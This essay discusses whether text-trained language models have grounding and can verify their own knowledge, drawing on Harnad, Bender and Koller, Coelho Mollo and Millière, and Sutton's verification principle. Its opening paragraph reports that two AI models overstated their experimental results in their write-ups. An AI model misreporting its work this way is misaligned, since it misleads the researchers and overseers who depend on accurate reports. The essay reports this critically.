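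GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public game in Rodionov's study, but that success did not carry over to this task. However, the games and this task differ in more than their feedback. A game has few rules, and its designer has made sure that people can discover them, while inventing a training method also takes a good idea.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both ran experiments but overstated the results in their write-ups. A game prevents this kind of error because its software determines whether a level is complete, whatever the model writes. In research, the model that runs the experiments often also chooses which ones to report and interprets them. Someone else then has to repeat the measurements to learn how large the improvement was.

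## Grounding and whether a text-trained model has anything to check against

Unlike a model that runs experiments, a model that has only read text has no measurements of its own to compare its claims with. It may give 98 m as a car's stopping distance on black ice, but everything it has learned about ice came from people's words. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model's word "ice" refers to ice at all, and whether the model could ever detect that its figure was wrong.

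### A dictionary and an octopus

Grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad considered computer programs that handle symbols purely by their shape. People can interpret the symbols, but then the meaning is in their heads. Harnad asked how the meaning could be in the system itself.

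Harnad illustrates the grounding problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would be very hard, since every entry leads only to other entries. It might be possible, because scholars have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, using a first language and their experience of the world. He thinks that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary, and a program that has only symbols is in the same position.

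In his own solution, a system first learns detectors that pick out categories, such as ice and transparent things, from its sensor input, and it names these categories with words. It can then learn more words from descriptions, for example that black ice is transparent ice.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the same worry to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and those intentions are about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

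The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. GPT-2, an early language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

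The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models behave. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that later models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. The octopus had listened to only two people, while a language model's training text includes advice from many people who have built things and encountered bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore imagine an octopus that never gives itself away, and ask whether its messages would mean anything.

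### What might connect a vector to ice

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and Harnad's question applies to vectors too. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that researchers use "grounding" for several kinds of link, connecting a word to images and movements, to other words, to an understanding shared by two speakers, or to entries in a database. All of these links connect one representation with another. Harnad's question is about the link between a representation and the thing it represents, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding.

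Most philosophical theories of representation explain this link by causes and history. A state must carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, and evolution or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. This history makes error possible. A nerve cell that evolved to detect edges is in error when it fires and there is no edge, whereas smoke can't be wrong about fire because it has no such function.

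Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can meet both requirements. On their account, the model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote the text, which adds one more step to the chain of testimony that people already rely on. Most people, for example, know of enriched uranium only through others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

Fine-tuning with human feedback provides this history. People rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This training preserves internal states that help produce true answers, so their function is to carry information about the world. They can have this function even if they perform it badly, just as prey animals' frequent false alarms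 are still about predators.

It follows that a system's words can refer to things without the system having a body, and that having a body doesn't guarantee that they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model splits a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that other software carries out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot came back with an apple, so the robot's contact with apples does nothing to connect the model's word "apple" to them. In a 2026 blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the training of some newer robot models combines images, language and movement, so success in the world helps determine which internal states training preserves. They also stress that a state can be about something without the system understanding anything.

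Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that this theory of representation became credible through its application to animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world derives from that of the human raters.

The objection is partly right. If a rater looks at a photo of an icy road, takes it for dry and rewards the answer "14 m", training preserves whatever internal state produced that answer. Human feedback selects for agreement with raters, which coincides with truth only where the raters know the truth. The model's "ice" may still refer to ice, since people also refer to things they are wrong about. But even a well-grounded model can be wrong about ice and have no way to find out.

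### Trying to sit

The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2001) distinguishes grounding from verification. He imagines a robot with a visual detector that activates in front of chairs. The detector is grounded because a camera connects it to real chairs. But if it activates in front of a cardboard chair in a shop window, the robot cannot discover the error, and a person has to point it out.

Suppose the robot can also try to sit and measure whether it succeeded. If it sits on the cardboard chair and falls, it can use the failure to correct its detector. Sutton writes that such a robot could maintain its recogniser of a "sittable thing" on its own. This category differs somewhat from "chair", since a sturdy table would pass the test and a doll's chair would fail. A system that learns from outcomes learns the categories its tests can distinguish, so people may still have to tell it which sittable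 things they call chairs.

A body gives a system outcomes to check its knowledge against, but someone has to build in the check. Sutton complained that the robots of the time had plenty of grounded knowledge and almost no way to verify it. If a robot classified something as a doorway and then couldn't pass through it, it didn't get better at recognizing doorways unless people intervened. The problem persists. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, a safety filter based on ensemble disagreement let a car hit an obstacle in a slippery zone, although the car's own movement showed that something had changed.

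Verifying a fact also takes much more work than stating it. Saying that the lunchroom is one floor down takes only a few words. To check this, a robot has to find the stairs, open doors and work around a closed staircase. It also needs a way to test whether it has reached the lunchroom, because getting there isn't enough to verify the claim.

### The argument against language models

In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without people's help. Sutton thought that the great majority of AI systems at the time could not check their own knowledge. The exceptions were systems that search, such as planners and game-playing programs, and even these usually verified only their choice of action. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, verified its choice of move by searching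 through the positions that could follow, but it never assessed the function it used to score those positions, which people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did improve its own scoring function. Large databases of facts entered by hand, such as CYC, may contain the statement that birds have wings, but they have no way to check it.

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton applied this view to language models. Together with the principle from 2001, the argument runs as follows:

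1. A system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify it.
2. To verify knowledge about the world, a system has to predict something and compare the prediction with what happens.
3. A model trained to imitate text learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen.
4. Such a model therefore cannot maintain its knowledge of the world by itself.

Sutton contrasts this with knowledge about a system's own stream of actions and sensations. For example, a car can predict its speed after half a second of hard braking and soon test that prediction. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that a language model also makes predictions, because anyone can ask it what a user will probably say next. Sutton replied that the model will answer, but that nothing in it changes if the user then says something else.

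In a 2026 talk, Sutton extended the argument to scientific discovery. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps those that work. Generative models produce plenty of variation. Suppose a model lists ten ways to shorten a car's braking distance, and one is new and effective. Unless something tests the ten ideas, nothing separates the good one from the others.

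Sutton limits this criticism to models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. He counts AlphaGo (which plays Go), AlphaProof (which proves theorems) and Claude Code (a programming agent) among the systems capable of true discovery. In each case, the evaluation comes from outside the network that generates the output: from the result of a game, a proof checker or a program run. Many language models now run code and use other tools, so the criticism applies to fewer systems than it first seems to.

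His list also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it fits less well. AlphaFold learned from shapes that researchers had determined in laboratories. It can estimate its confidence in a new prediction, but it has no measurement of that protein to compare with the prediction. If AlphaFold counts as a discoverer, then a system can discover things using checks that other people carried out earlier, and a language model might do the same with text.

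### Having knowledge and maintaining it

When Sutton proposed the principle in 2001, he also predicted that systems unable to verify their own knowledge would always be brittle and unreliable, and no larger than people could monitor and understand. He was wrong about size, since language models contain far more knowledge than any team could check, and much of it is correct.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton says a language model's knowledge is correct because people made sure of it in the later stages of training and then froze the model. That can be only part of the explanation, because those people saw a tiny fraction of what the model can say. Most of the checking happened earlier, when the people who wrote the training text measured things, looked them up or corrected one another.

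Sutton's principle is much more convincing for maintaining knowledge than for having it. A system can have a lot of knowledge that it cannot verify, as a printed encyclopedia does. Maintaining knowledge is harder, because the system has to find out when something it has learned is wrong or no longer true.

The requirement of an outcome also has an exception in mathematics. Patel mentioned that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training with reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but it has to learn what happens in the physical world.

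### Text that reports what happened

Text can teach a model about the world as well as about what people say, because people often describe what happened. Suppose a police report in the training data states that a driver braked at 50 km/h and the car stopped after 98 m. To predict the distance, a model has to predict the outcome of the braking. If it expected 14 m, training adjusts its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make 98 m more likely. Training therefore compares the model's prediction with an outcome, although someone else observed that outcome.

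Patel raised this point too, asking whether next-word prediction isn't literally a prediction followed by an update on surprise. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response to one. But a moment later he argued that predicting words is no real goal, because they "come at you" and predicting them doesn't influence them. This second argument treats words as observations. Both descriptions seem right, but for different stages. During training, the words come from outside the model and can contradict its prediction. In use, the model writes the words itself, and nothing contradicts them unless a user or a tool responds.

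Bender and Koller make a similar concession about computer code. They had argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do, because the training data doesn't show what happens when they run. Colleagues pointed out that published code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers have equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they call this partial grounding. Like a unit test, the police report pairs an action, in this case braking, with its result.

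Written records of other people's outcomes are a biased sample, because those people decided what to try and what to write down. Drivers report accidents but rarely describe an uneventful stop. Bender and Koller note that how often something is mentioned can differ from how often it occurs. They give the example of four-legged dogs, presumably because people seldom mention the legs of a dog that has all four. A model that estimated frequencies from such text would overestimate the share of dogs without four legs and the share of stops that involve a long skid.

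Text also contains some corrections, in which one person says that another was wrong. These are valuable because a detector of false statements can need examples labelled as false as well as true ones, as Karbasi and colleagues proved. But people haven't written corrections for most of the mistakes a model could make.

### After training ends

Training compares each of the model's predictions with the next word of the text. This comparison stops when developers release the model, and its weights usually stay the same afterward. If a driver tells the model that the bridge was icy, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but the next driver gets the old answer unless the software has saved the correction.

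Sutton told Patel that language models make no changes at all in response to what happens, but this is no longer true of their behaviour. On ARC-AGI-3, models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from the results of their own moves, which required revising their theories after surprises. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, makes a more careful claim in an interview published by Sequoia Capital. He says that new context changes a model's state and that the model has learned to use this context, but that the weights that produce its concepts and skills do not change.

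Sutton and Javed think that world models have to change, because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains many other such systems. Every world model is therefore a rough approximation, and a useful one has to fit the part of the world where the system is. If a car moves from Spain to northern Norway, its model needs to be accurate about different roads. Javed compares this with people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

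Some commercial models already keep learning. Javed mentions two from the programming company Cursor, which updates their weights with data from many users at once. Large batches are necessary because updating on a single example tends to damage what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this problem totally curable. His remedy gives every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, and keeps adding new units with random weights to replace the variety lost in training. Javed expects a large model would have to learn this way from the beginning, so Sutton's claim has not yet been tested on one.

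However, updating the weights does not verify what they contain. If the users' data record which suggestions programmers accepted, the model learns what programmers accept, which may include code with a hidden bug. In Sutton's terms, the model would retain what it learned, but the evaluation would be weak.

### Are other people's checks enough?

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the words "by itself". People also learn most of what they know from others, and nobody repeats every experiment in a physics textbook. Sutton doesn't deny the value of such knowledge. In the 2026 interview, he says that prior knowledge and new learning should work together, but that researchers fond of human knowledge have tended to neglect learning in practice.

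He and Javed object to depending permanently on people to notice errors. The interviewers pointed out that several self-driving car companies have trained their systems mainly in simulators, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had presumably compared the simulator with real roads and corrected the differences they could not accept, probably several times. People would have to repeat that checking for every new kind of task. Whether this is a serious limit depends on how many tasks are worth a team of engineers and how often the world changes without the team noticing.

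Some knowledge can't be learned from others. Javed gives the example of pronouncing "Paris". If he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound, so only he can find out which movements work for him. Similarly, other cars' braking distances are only a rough guide to the braking distance of a car with worn tyres.

The state of a particular road is easier to share. A car that has just braked on an icy bridge could send its measurement to the cars behind it, and they could slow down without skidding first. They would be relying entirely on another car's measurement, but it would be recent and about the right bridge. The first car to cross after the bridge froze would have no such report.
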